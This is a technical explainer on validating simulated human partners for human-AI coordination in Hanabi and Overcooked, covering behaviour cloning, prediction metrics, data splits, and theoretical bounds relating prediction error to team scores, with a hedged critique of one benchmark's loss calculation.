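# Validating simulated human partners by how well they predict human moves in cooperative games

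## Simulated human partners and why they need checking

A simulated human partner is a program that takes a person's place in a cooperative game. Researchers use these programs to train AI teammates with a partner that plays roughly as people do, and later to measure how well the trained agents cooperate. They usually make one by collecting recordings of people playing and fitting a model to the players' moves. A simulated partner that learns from human play is called a *human proxy*.

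Researchers use simulated partners mostly for practical reasons, since tests with people take money and time to arrange. For *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people play the card game Hanabi with AI agents. They advertised on Reddit, Twitter, Facebook, a board-game forum and two Discord channels. Testers who finished their games received a gift card of $40 or $80, and a separate group of expert players were paid for both waiting and playing. Each tester booked a slot of 45 to 60 minutes to play with two AI agents and one expert. Fifty-six testers took part across all skill levels. Even with a second experiment, the researchers could not gather enough games to test each component of their method separately or to compare more agents.

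Such tests are also hard to repeat. A second team will recruit different people, and Hu, Wu and colleagues warn that the mix of testers strongly affects the scores. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, note that players also tire, pick up cues from a partner's eye movements or thinking time, and, in online game rooms, often quit once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the records. A proxy has none of these problems and can play a thousand games with every candidate agent under the same conditions. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built theirs for this purpose.

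Measurements made with a simulated partner can be cheap and repeatable but still wrong. The scores are informative about people only if the simulated partner resembles people in the ways that affect the score. Researchers often argue that it does because it predicts human moves in *held-out games*, which are recorded human games that they kept out of training and used only for testing.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

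Most of the evidence comes from two games, which are difficult for quite different reasons.

In Hanabi, two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards; each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so that everyone sees a hand except its owner. On a turn a player does one of three things:

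- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches it. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- **Discard.** The player throws a card away, draws a new one and recovers a token.
- **Play.** The player puts a card down. If it is the next card its stack needs, it stays there. If it is not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

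Completing a stack also returns a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one last turn after the deck runs out. The team scores one point per card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores zero if it loses all three lives. Bard and colleagues point out that this zero follows the published rules but that in much of the earlier research such teams kept their points, so Hanabi scores from different papers are not always comparable.

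Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams make up the difference by reading more into a hint than it literally states. Suppose no red card is on the table yet, and a player tells a teammate, "this card is red". The teammate still does not know the rank, but there would be little point in mentioning the card unless it was playable, so the teammate plays it, and it turns out to be the red 1. A shared rule that gives a move a meaning beyond its literal content is a *convention*. According to Bard and colleagues, beginners arrive at this one in their first game. Other conventions are arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a pair of agents for which the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card".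 This works well for the pair, but a newcomer would have no way of guessing it.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) wrote a simplified version of the video game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid, and nothing in the game is hidden from either player. At each time step, each cook can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and the cooks try to deliver as many as they can before time runs out.

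The game is hard because the cooks have to move around each other and divide the work. One of the five layouts is so cramped that the cooks easily collide, and in another neither cook can finish a soup alone. Conventions matter too. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, two cooks who both walk clockwise never meet head-on.

### How a clone learns

The simplest human proxy comes from *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to train a model to predict a player's move from what the player saw. Each recorded turn is one training example. In Overcooked, the input might encode a cook who holds an onion and faces a pot with two onions in it, and the label is whatever the person did next, most likely "interact". The trained model, called the *clone*, gives a probability to each of the six actions in any situation. It plays by taking the most probable action or sampling one according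 to these probabilities.

Clones are trained on very different amounts of data. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games per kitchen and compensated by giving the clone 64 hand-chosen features of each situation, such as the distance to the nearest onion. Hu, Wu and colleagues trained their Hanabi clone on about 235,000 games. A Hanabi clone also needs the game's history as input, because a hint from five turns ago may explain why a card is safe to play now.

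This procedure does not give the clone any information about the goal of the game. The clone learns people's mistakes along with their good moves, and it has no examples of situations that people never got into. The second weakness is an example of *distribution shift*, the difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those that arise in use.

### Self-play, cross-play and best response

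The main alternative to copying people is self-play, in which an agent learns by trial and error with copies of itself as teammates. Its *self-play score* is the team score it gets with those copies, and its *cross-play score* is the one it gets with a separately trained agent.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to show how far apart self-play and cross-play scores can be. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever. If they pull the same lever, the team earns what it is worth, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, the team earns nothing. An agent trained in self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, say the fourth, and gets a self-play score of 1. A separately trained agent may have settled on the seventh, in which case the pair scores zero. Averaged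 over many pairs of separately trained agents, the cross-play score is 1/9, or about 0.11. The agents would earn 0.9 every time if they both chose the tenth lever, but self-play training never leads them to it because the other levers are worth more.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the current formal definition for two players. Write J(A, B) for the expected team score with agent A in the first seat and agent B in the second. Then

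XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A, B) + J(B, A) ]

so that each agent takes each seat once. To assess a training method, researchers train several agents with it, pair every agent with every other, and subtract the average cross-play score from the average self-play score. In the lever game the gap is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. Wolski and colleagues read a large gap as a sign that agents depend on arbitrary conventions from training, the kind that Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, call "handshakes".

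A small gap suggests that AI agents coordinate well with one another, but it gives little evidence about how they would do with people. Two agents may both have learned to pull the 0.9 lever and still fail to coordinate with a person who picks the leftmost lever because it is leftmost. Hu, Lerer and colleagues deliberately leave such cues out of their problem, but real games contain them and people use them.

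A *best response* is a policy (a rule for choosing moves) trained to get the highest team score with one fixed partner. Suppose a partner pulls the 0.9 lever 60% of the time and the fourth lever otherwise. Always pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.54 on average and always pulling the fourth earns 0.40, so the best response is to always pull the 0.9 lever. Hu, Lerer and colleagues remark that anyone who could accurately predict what people do in any situation would only need to learn a best response to cooperate with them.

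The condition "in any given situation" is hard to meet. If the model behind the percentages above is faulty, and the real partner pulls the fourth lever 60% of the time, the supposed best response earns 0.36 where the fourth lever would earn 0.60. Hu, Wu and colleagues add that training tends to make such errors worse, because an agent that practises with a flawed model for long enough may find odd moves that improve the model's play but would confuse a person.

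### Why a teammate's mistakes cost more than an opponent's

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go without any model of human players. Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to explain why cooperation should need one. In each tree, the AI agent chooses a branch, then the human chooses, and their choices determine the payoff.

One tree is a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent goes right, because a competent opponent would then hold it to 3, and that is the best it can count on. The human blunders, and the agent gets 7. In the other tree, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left, because a competent partner would then choose the branch worth 8 to both. The human blunders, and both get 1. In both trees, the agent assumed the human would play perfectly. This was harmless in the zero-sum game, where a human mistake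 could only help the agent, but it led to the worst outcome in the tree when the two shared a payoff.

Bard and colleagues point out that in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy (one from a set in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. There is no such guarantee in Hanabi, and a strategy's value depends on what the teammates do.

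Carroll and colleagues also describe a case from their kitchen game in which one soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. Given the layout, the efficient plan is for the human to fetch the onion while the agent delivers the soup, but the human is standing next to the dishes and is evidently about to take one. An agent that assumes an optimal partner keeps walking towards its own dishes, so both go for a dish and nobody brings the onion. To predict the team's score in that kitchen, a simulated human has to reach for the dish too, which means it must be inefficient in roughly the same situations as people are.

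### Training partner and examiner

Carroll and colleagues used separate clones for training and evaluation. They split the recordings for each kitchen into two sets and trained a clone on each. An agent learned a best response to one clone, and they scored the finished agents on games played with the other.

A simulated partner used for training can be fairly crude and still do its job, because what matters is the resulting agent, and a later test with people can reveal any bad habits it learned. When a simulated partner is used for evaluation, no later test catches its errors unless someone goes back to human testers, which is the expense it was meant to avoid. Those errors go straight into the published scores and may change which agent ranks first. An evaluation partner also has to handle a wider range of behaviour. A training partner plays with one learning agent, while an evaluation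 partner has to respond as a person would to every agent submitted, including agents with conventions that no person has ever used.

If the clones used for training and testing are built by the same method from the same pool of players, they probably share some errors. An agent that learns to exploit those errors in training will then be rewarded for it again in the test. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their training clone is very likely closer to their test clone than to a real human. Building the two clones from separate recordings protects against memorising particular games, but it does much less about faults that come from the method itself.

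### From predicted moves to team scores

The case for trusting an examiner on the strength of its predictions has three steps:

1. The model predicts moves that people made in games it did not train on.
2. So the model is human-like.
3. So the score an agent gets with the model indicates the score it would get with people.

Few researchers would state the argument this strongly. Dizdarević and colleagues treat action prediction as one of several signs of human-likeness, alongside team play with clones and statistics on how often players give hints. They also write that the "ultimate validation" of their proxies requires play with real people. Still, prediction is the evidence based most directly on what people did, and any of the three steps can fail while the others hold.

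The claim about unseen moves may apply to a narrower group of players than it seems, because held-out games usually come from the same source as the training games. Dizdarević and colleagues collected all their games from one website, whose players follow one family of conventions. A model could therefore predict these players well and still do badly with people who learned Hanabi at home.

A proxy that predicts human moves well may still not play like a human, because recorded games contain only the situations that people reached. Once the proxy itself plays, its own errors and its partner's unfamiliar habits lead to situations outside those recordings. The clones of Carroll and colleagues sometimes got stuck walking into each other repeatedly, until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck clone act at random. A prediction score averaged over recorded human moves could easily miss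 this kind of fault. Rare errors can also ruin a game. In the Hanabi data of Dizdarević and colleagues, a two-player game lasts about 66 turns, or 33 for each player, and three bad plays in one player's 33 turns are enough to reduce the team's score to zero.

Even a proxy that plays as people do in recorded games may give misleading scores, because people adjust to an unfamiliar partner as they play. The Overcooked clones receive only the current state of the kitchen, so they cannot learn a partner's habits during a game. The Hanabi proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues take the whole history as input, so they can react to surprising moves, but not necessarily as a person would.

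The conclusion can also be true when the argument for it is bad. A proxy with quite inhuman quirks could still rank a set of agents correctly if the quirks lower every agent's score by about the same amount.

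## How prediction of human moves is scored

A prediction test goes through recorded human games turn by turn and compares the model's forecast with what the player did. In Hanabi it works like this:

1. Take a held-out game. Dizdarević and colleagues set aside 858 two-player games and 221 three-player games for testing.
2. Pick one player and reconstruct what that player had seen and done before each turn. This *action-observation history* includes the teammates' cards, the hints and all earlier moves, but not the player's own cards.
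3. Feed the model the history up to the player's next turn and read off the probability it gives to each possible move.
4. Look up the move the human made. Note how much probability the model gave it and where it ranked.
5. Add the human's move to the history, even if the model expected a different one, and go on to the player's next turn.
6. Do the same for every player in every test game and average the results.

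Step 5 is *teacher forcing*, which means adding the human's actual move to the history even when the model predicted a different one. Suppose the model predicts a discard but the human gives a hint. If the discard went into the history, the rest of the recording would be useless, because the teammate's next move was a reply to the hint. Teacher forcing avoids this problem. It also makes scores easy to compare, because all models are scored on the same histories. The drawback is that a model's errors don't affect the later turns. A model that would lose all three lives by turn 20 if it played by itself still gets another 46 turns of sensible human play to predict.

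### Accuracy, top-k accuracy and cross-entropy loss

Number the human moves in the test games from 1 to N. Write hᵢ for the history before move i, aᵢ for the move the human made, and q(a | hᵢ) for the probability the model gave to move a. *Prediction accuracy* is the share of human moves that the model ranked as most likely:

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ aᵢ has the highest q(a | hᵢ) ]

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. *Top-k accuracy* is more lenient and counts a success whenever the human's move is among the model's k most likely moves:

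top-k accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ aᵢ is among the k moves with the highest q(a | hᵢ) ]

*Cross-entropy loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human's move:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln q(aᵢ | hᵢ)

A lower score is better. A move adds 0 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 2.30 at 0.1 and 6.91 at 0.001.

Dizdarević and colleagues report top-k accuracy in Hanabi for the top 10% and 20% of moves, on the grounds that several moves are often reasonable. According to PettingZoo, a software library of multi-agent games, the standard hand for two or three players is five cards. A player can play or discard any of the five, or hint one of five colours or five ranks. This gives 20 possible moves with two players, so k is 2 and 4. With three players there are 30, because a hint can go to either teammate, so k is 3 and 6.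 Many of these moves are unavailable on a given turn, which makes the targets easier to hit. When a two-player team has no hint tokens left, for example, only ten moves remain, and a random ordering of them would put the human's move in the top four 40% of the time.

Accuracy depends only on how the model ranks the moves, while the loss depends on the probabilities it gives them. If a human proxy always plays its most probable move, only the top of the ranking affects play, so accuracy matters more. If the proxy samples its moves, the loss is more informative, because a proxy that gives a disastrous move a 5% probability each turn will play it about once in 20 turns.

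Papers may also differ in whether they sample predictions from the model or take its most likely action each time. Carroll and colleagues measured accuracy in Overcooked over 100 evaluation runs per model, which suggests that they sampled. Sampling lowers the accuracy of a model that spreads its probability over several actions, even if it always ranks the human's actual move first.

### How much of human play is predictable

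People do not all make the same move in the same position, so even a perfect model will make errors. Suppose many people could face the same history h, and write p(a | h) for the share who would choose move a. The model's expected loss at h is then

−Σₐ p(a | h) ln q(a | h) = −Σₐ p(a | h) ln p(a | h) + Σₐ p(a | h) ln [ p(a | h) / q(a | h) ]

To check this, split the last logarithm into ln p − ln q; the two ln p terms cancel. In short,

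expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term, H(p), is the *entropy* of human choice. It is zero if everyone makes the same move and grows as people's choices become more varied. The second term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the extra loss when the model's probabilities differ from the human shares. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model matches those shares exactly.

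The expected loss therefore cannot fall below the entropy. For the same reason, expected accuracy cannot exceed the average of maxₐ p(a | h), which a model reaches by always predicting the most common move for each h.

If 60% of people would play a card in some position, 30% would give a certain hint and 10% would discard, the entropy is 0.90 nats and the highest possible accuracy is 60%. A model that assigns these moves probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% also reaches 60% accuracy, but its expected log loss is 1.26 nats. KL divergence accounts for 0.36 nats of this loss, which a better model could remove.

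The human proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues rank the human's move first on 63% of moves in two-player games. Judging this figure requires knowing how often people in the same position choose the same move. If people choose the most popular move 65% of the time in a typical position, 63% is close to the highest accuracy possible, but if they choose it 95% of the time, the proxies miss a third of what could be predicted.

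The lowest achievable loss also depends on what information the model has about the player. Suppose that in some position half of all players always play a card and the other half always discard. Without information about the player's group, a model's best forecast is 50% for each move, which gives a loss of 0.69 and an accuracy of 50%. A model given the player's group can predict every move. A Hanabi model might infer the group from the player's earlier moves, but the Overcooked clones of Carroll and colleagues cannot, because they receive no history. Even when 50% is the best possible forecast, a proxy that sampled its moves from it would sometimes play and sometimes discard in the same position, which no real player in this example does.

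### Reference points

The lowest sensible standard is a uniform guess over the legal moves. If all 20 moves in two-player Hanabi were legal, the guess would have an accuracy of 5% and a loss of ln 20, or 3.00. But a team with all eight hint tokens cannot discard, and a team with none cannot hint. With no tokens, only ten moves remain, so the guess has an accuracy of 10% and a loss of 2.30. A fair baseline therefore uses the legal moves on each turn and averages over the test games. Hanabi software often lists these moves; PettingZoo, for example, supplies them as a vector of ones and zeros. In Overcooked, a uniform guess among the six actions has an accuracy of 17% and a loss of 1.79.

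This baseline is easy to beat. If the cooks stood still on half the time steps, a model that always predicted "do nothing" would reach 50% accuracy without any information about the kitchen. It therefore makes sense to report the accuracy of always predicting the most common move as a second baseline.

A clone trained on all the available data shows how much a model can predict in practice. For two-player Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues report 67% accuracy for such clones, compared with 46% for clones trained on only 1,000 games. The accuracy ceiling is therefore at least 67%, apart from sampling error, and may be well above that. During training, the researchers kept the version of each clone with the highest self-play score rather than the one with the lowest prediction loss, so a better predictor may have existed at another point in the same training run.

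The comparison with a clone has another advantage. All models in the same test face the same human entropy, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from another:

loss(proxy) − loss(clone) = KL(p‖proxy) − KL(p‖clone)

In two-player Hanabi, the proxies have a loss of 0.54 and the clones 0.48. The difference of 0.06 measures how much further the proxies' probabilities are from human choices than the clones' are, even though nobody knows how much of the 0.48 is entropy.

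The small gap is less surprising given how Dizdarević and colleagues made the proxies. They started from a clone and trained it further in self-play, with a penalty for diverging from the clone. The penalty is a KL divergence with the clone's probabilities in place of p, so it directly discourages the kind of drift that the prediction test measures. But they calculate it on the proxies' own games, so it does not guarantee a good score on human games.

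The most direct reference would be a second human in the same position. If two people drawn at random would make the same move with probability c, then c = Σₐ p(a | h)². Averaged over positions, c puts limits on the two unknown quantities:

c ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ √c and entropy ≥ −ln c

In the example with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, c is 0.46. This value alone implies that the ceiling is between 46% and 68% and that the entropy is at least 0.78. The true values are 60% and 0.90.

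Recorded games rarely show how often two people would choose the same move in the same position, because two Hanabi games almost never reach the same position after the first few turns. To measure this, researchers would have to show saved positions to several players and ask each for a move. Opening moves might be an exception, because the first player's position depends only on the deal. If several teams played the same deal, their first moves would show how often people agree. Dizdarević and colleagues compare their proxies with clones rather than with a second human, so their results do not narrow the ceiling beyond "67% or more".

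### Equal accuracy, very different loss

Suppose a human player has three legal moves each turn, and two models always rank them in the same order. The player makes the top-ranked move 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. A cautious model assigns the three moves probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. An overconfident model assigns 99.98% to the top move and 0.01% to each of the others.

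| Model | Top move | Each other move | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.60 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.95 |
| Overconfident | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 60% | 3.68 |
| Overconfident, with a floor of 0.001 | 0.9998 | 0.001 | 60% | 2.76 |
| Overconfident, with a temperature of 8.4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 60% | 0.95 |

The overconfident model's loss is almost zero on the turns it gets right but 9.21 on each turn it gets wrong. With errors on 40% of turns, its average loss is 3.68, far worse than the 1.10 of a uniform guess among three moves. If both models sampled their predictions, the overconfident one would have the higher accuracy, 60% against 44%.

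Agents trained for a high team score tend to resemble the overconfident model. Once an agent finds a move that works with its training partner, it gains nothing by keeping probability on alternatives that a human might prefer. A best-response agent tested by Dizdarević and colleagues has a two-player loss of about 11, more than three times that of a uniform guess over 20 moves. Yet it ranks the human's move first 25% of the time, much better than chance.

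Since the logarithm has no lower limit, a few moves with probabilities near zero can dominate the average, and a probability that the computer rounds to zero makes the loss infinite. Carroll and colleagues therefore raised any probability below 0.001 for the human's move to 0.001, which capped the loss on any one move at 6.91. The smallest probability their human models gave to a correct action was about ten times this floor, so the floor should have little or no effect on them. It lowered the losses of the agents trained with other AI agents most, because these most often gave the human's move a probability near zero. The gap between clones and self-play agents would therefore have been wider without the floor.

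A floor can also change which of two agents scores better. Suppose one agent errs on 30% of moves and gives the human's move a probability of one in a hundred million each time, while another errs on 50% of moves and gives it one in a thousand. If both are certain on the moves they get right, their losses are 5.5 and 3.5, so the agent with more errors scores better. With a floor of 0.001, the first agent's loss drops to 2.1 and the order reverses, so readers need to know the floor to interpret the loss. Raising probabilities to the floor can also make them add up to more than 1, and then the loss no longer splits exactly into entropy and KL divergence. Mixing the model's forecast with a small share of uniform guessing avoids this problem.

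A temperature adjustment is a better way to separate overconfidence from real disagreement with human players. It replaces each probability q with q^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Any temperature T above 1 flattens the forecast but doesn't change the ranking, so accuracy and top-k accuracy stay the same. In the example, a temperature of 8.4 turns the overconfident model into the cautious one. Researchers would choose T on a separate set of validation games and then apply it to the test games. If the loss is still high after that, the agent gives low ranks to moves that people make, which a temperature adjustment cannot fix.

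Some agents don't assign probabilities to moves. Hu, Wu and colleagues train their best response with Q-learning, which estimates the future score for each move, and the agent picks the move with the highest estimate. To calculate a cross-entropy loss for such an agent, the estimates must be converted into probabilities. The usual formula for this includes a temperature parameter, so the loss depends partly on the temperature chosen.

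### Waiting turns in the Hanabi challenge

Players in Hanabi take turns, so in a three-player game each player waits for two turns out of three. A model can predict with certainty that a waiting player will do nothing. If a test counts those turns as predictions, they add almost nothing to the total loss but increase the number of predictions it is averaged over, so the average loss comes out too low.

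The materials of the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) suggest that its loss has this problem. The training formula of Dizdarević and colleagues averages over every time step in a player's record. According to *Data Details*, a page of the challenge's documentation, the files store an action for each player at each step. The two-player file, for example, has an array of 1,858 games by 89 steps by 2 players. The replay code in AH2AC2's *Tutorial* also passes one action per player to the game at every step, regardless of whose turn it is. The action stored for a waiting player is presumably the "no-op", a placeholder for doing nothing.

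The published results are consistent with this. The proxies' accuracy falls from 63% in two-player games to 43% and 44% in three-player games. Their losses rise less than this drop would suggest, from 0.53 and 0.54 to 0.63 and 0.60.

The first three-player proxy's loss is in fact too low to come from the same moves as its accuracy. It ranks the human's move first 43% of the time, in the top three 71% of the time and in the top six 87% of the time. A move in second or third place cannot have a probability above 1/2, so it costs at least ln 2, or 0.69. By the same reasoning, a move in fourth to sixth place costs at least 1.39 and a move further down at least 1.95. Even if all the top-ranked moves cost nothing, the average would be at least

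0.28 × 0.69 + 0.16 × 1.39 + 0.13 × 1.95 ≈ 0.67

The published loss of 0.63 is lower than the minimum its accuracy allows, by more than rounding can explain. The other three-player proxy also has a published loss below its minimum (0.60 against 0.64). So the loss must include some easy steps that the accuracy leaves out. The accuracy probably covers only real decisions. If it counted waiting steps as correct predictions, every three-player model would score at least 67%, but one best-response agent scores 7%.

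Waiting turns are the most likely explanation, but the no-ops after the end of each game are another possible one. The files contain these because games differ in length. The average open two-player game lasts about 65 turns, so they fill roughly a quarter of the 89 steps. A similar share in the three-player data would resolve the contradiction if the loss included it. However, the data loader described in AH2AC2's *Dataset Object & Data Loader* supplies masks for the length of each game, which would make these steps easy to leave out. The claim that the loss includes waiting turns is therefore an inference from the data format and the published numbers, and it would need to be checked against the evaluation code.

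If waiting turns explain the whole effect, the loss per real decision is about twice the published figure for two players and three times the figure for three players. The proxies' losses would then be about 1.1 for two players and 1.8 to 1.9 for three, which fits the difference in accuracy. Comparisons between agents in games with the same number of players would hardly change, since all their losses shrink by the same factor. But a published two-player loss from the challenge would not be comparable with a three-player loss, a loss from another study, or the 3.00 loss of a uniform guess, which would be about 1.5 on the published two-player scale.

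### What the test games share with the training games

"Held-out" can mean several things, depending on how researchers divide their recordings.

| Split by | What the test data can share with the training data | What a good score is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Players, pairs and the rest of the same game | Filling gaps in games the model has mostly seen |
| Game | Players and pairs | Predicting familiar people in new games |
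| Pair | Players, each with other partners | Predicting familiar people in new partnerships |
| Player | The community and its conventions | Predicting new people from the same community |
| Convention group | Only the rules of the game | Predicting people who learned to play differently |

Assigning individual moves to the training and test sets makes the test too easy in both games. Consecutive time steps in Overcooked are often nearly identical, so a test move may have an almost exact copy in the training data. In Hanabi, the history for turn 30 includes the move from turn 20, so if turn 30 is in the training set and turn 20 is in the test set, the training data contains the move the model is tested on.

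Dizdarević et al. and Carroll et al. both split their recordings by game. Carroll et al., who used Overcooked, assigned each game to one of two groups before separating the two cooks' moves, so both cooks' moves from a game stayed in the same group. Otherwise, a clone could have been trained on one cook's moves and tested on the partner's moves from the same game.

A random split by game can still put the same player in both the training and test sets. The two-player Hanabi test set contains less than 1% of the recorded games. If the researchers drew these at random, almost anyone in the test set who has played a dozen other games on the site will also be in the training set. The model may then score well partly because it has learned the habits of regular players. The data loader can also shuffle the card colours to make up to 120 versions of each game, but this doesn't add any new players.

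Splitting the data by player takes more work because every game has at least two players. Researchers must either discard games that pair a training player with a test player, or score only the test player's moves in them. Outsiders cannot easily split the open Hanabi data this way, because the fields that AH2AC2 lists include game identifiers but no player identifiers.

A split by pair tests whether a model can predict moves in pairings that were not in its training data. Two regular partners may develop habits that neither has with anyone else, so a model trained on many of both players' games with other people could still mispredict them when they play together. Predicting play in a new pairing is quite close to what an evaluation proxy has to do, since the proxy always plays with a new partner.

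All the recorded Hanabi games follow the same family of conventions, the H-Group conventions, so no split of the data can test how well a model predicts moves under a different family. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the H-Group family contains many techniques and that stronger and weaker players mix them differently, so the data do include several styles of play.

The type of split also affects how certain a result is. Dizdarević and colleagues report standard errors of mostly 0.0 for their prediction losses, calculated across copies of a model trained from different random starting points. Retraining therefore gives nearly the same result, but these errors don't measure how much the result would change with another group of players. The roughly 56,000 moves in the two-player test games are also not independent evidence, because moves by the same player in the same game tend to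 resemble each other. A proper estimate of the uncertainty would resample whole games, or whole players if their identities are known.

Researchers also filter their recordings, which narrows the test however they split the data. Carroll and colleagues scored their models' predictions on games that people played with AI agents, so the partners differed from those in the training recordings. They first removed 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, suspecting that these participants were trying to find out where the agent would fail. The Hanabi recordings contain no games in which a team lost all its lives and scored zero. Their lowest score is 1 point with two players and 2 with three.

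## What accurate prediction guarantees about team scores

If a proxy's move probabilities are close enough to a human's, an agent must get similar team scores with the two partners. A short calculation bounds the difference in scores, but for Hanabi the bound is discouragingly loose.

Write π for the tested agent, h for the human, m for the proxy and s for the history before one of the partner's moves. J(π, h) is the expected team score with the human and J(π, m) the expected score with the proxy. The *total variation distance* between the two partners after history s is

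TV(s) = ½ Σₐ | h(a | s) − m(a | s) |

The distance is 0 if the human and the proxy choose every move with the same probability and 1 if they never choose the same move. If the human plays a card 60% of the time and otherwise gives a hint, while the proxy does each half the time, the distance is 0.1.

The bound comes from replacing the proxy's moves with the human's one at a time:

1. Suppose the partner makes n moves in a game. Let Gₖ be the expected score when the human makes the first k of them and the proxy makes the rest. Then G₀ = J(π, m) and Gₙ = J(π, h).
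2. The games behind Gₖ₋₁ and Gₖ are the same up to the partner's move k. The proxy chooses that move in one and the human in the other, and the proxy makes all later moves in both.
3. Let Q(s, a) be the expected final score if the partner makes move a after history s and the proxy then takes over. The difference Gₖ − Gₖ₋₁ is the average of Σₐ [h(a | s) − m(a | s)] Q(s, a). The average runs over histories that π and h produce together, because the human made all the earlier moves.
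4. If the highest and lowest possible scores are R points apart, this sum cannot exceed R × TV(s) in either direction.
5. Adding up the n differences gives

| J(π, h) − J(π, m) | ≤ R Σₖ E[ TV(sₖ) ], with sₖ drawn from games between π and h.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound of this form for two-player zero-sum games in which later rewards count for less. The steps above involve only one score, so they also apply when the players share it.

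### The numbers for Hanabi

Two-player Hanabi has a score range of 25 points and about 33 moves per player. With an average distance of 0.01 per move, the two team scores could differ by up to 25 × 33 × 0.01 = 8.25 points. At an average distance of about 0.03, the bound reaches 25 points and no longer rules anything out, because two Hanabi scores can't differ by more than that.

*Pinsker's inequality* connects this distance to the KL divergence, the part of the cross-entropy loss that a better model could remove:

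TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Guaranteeing an average distance below 1/33 requires an average KL divergence below 2/33², or about 0.002 nats per move. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives a similar bound for a single learner. That bound grows with the square root of the KL divergence, and an example in the paper shows that it cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

No published Hanabi proxy comes near a divergence of 0.002 nats from human play. The two-player proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues have a loss 0.06 nats higher than their clones. A clone's divergence from human play cannot be negative, so the proxies' divergence is at least 0.06 nats on the recorded games. At that divergence, Pinsker's inequality allows a score gap of 143 points, so it guarantees nothing about scores in a game with a maximum of 25.

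Part of the trouble is that the calculation applies the inequality 33 times. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, get better results by comparing the probabilities of whole games. The KL divergence between whole games is the sum of the divergences at each move, so a single use of Pinsker's inequality gives

| J(π, h) − J(π, m) | ≤ R √(n × average KL / 2)

This version gives a nontrivial bound for Hanabi whenever the average divergence is below about 0.06 nats, a requirement thirty times weaker. A useful bound is still hard to achieve. A divergence of 0.06 nats leaves a possible gap of 24.9 points, and guaranteeing a gap of at most one point would require an average of about 0.0001 nats.

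Two other papers bound the ratio of the scores. According to *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), if two partners' probabilities for every move in every state agree within a factor of 1 ± ε, their team scores agree within a factor of (1 ± ε)ᵀ over T time steps. For ε = 0.01 and an Overcooked game of 400 steps, the score with a human could be anywhere from 0.02 to 54 times the score with the proxy. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) removes the exponent by requiring the probabilities of whole games to agree within a factor of 1 ± ε. A prediction score can't verify either condition, because it is an average and the conditions must hold for every move or every game.

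A proxy could give accurate team scores even if its divergence is far above 0.06 and the bound is empty, because the bound allows for the worst case, in which every disagreement changes the score by all 25 points and in the same direction. Suppose a player holds two cards that both partners know to be useless, and the human always discards the older one while the proxy always discards the newer one. The distance on that move is 1, the largest possible, but the score will usually be the same. Disagreements can also cancel out if the proxy is too cautious in some positions and too bold in others. Evidence that such a proxy's team scores are accurate would have to come from something other than its prediction loss.

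### Recorded games contain the wrong histories

The average in the bound runs over histories from games between people and the tested agent π. Held-out games are usually played between people, and teacher forcing keeps the model on those games' histories until the last turn. The prediction score is therefore the same whether π plays like a person or hints "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", although the second kind of agent will soon lead its partner into positions that appear in no recording.

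This is the distribution shift that matters most for an examiner. To carry a prediction score over to games with π, one needs to know how much more often a history occurs with π than in the recordings. Let C be the largest such ratio. If ε is the average distance on the recorded games, then

| J(π, h) − J(π, m) | ≤ C × R × n × ε

C can be very large even for an agent whose moves are all common among people. Suppose each of the agent's 33 moves is one that a person in its seat would make half the time. That exact sequence is then 2³³, or 8.6 billion, times as likely with the agent as with a person. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* that the corresponding factor in their own bound can grow exponentially with the length of the game. If the agent makes even one move that people never make, C is infinite.

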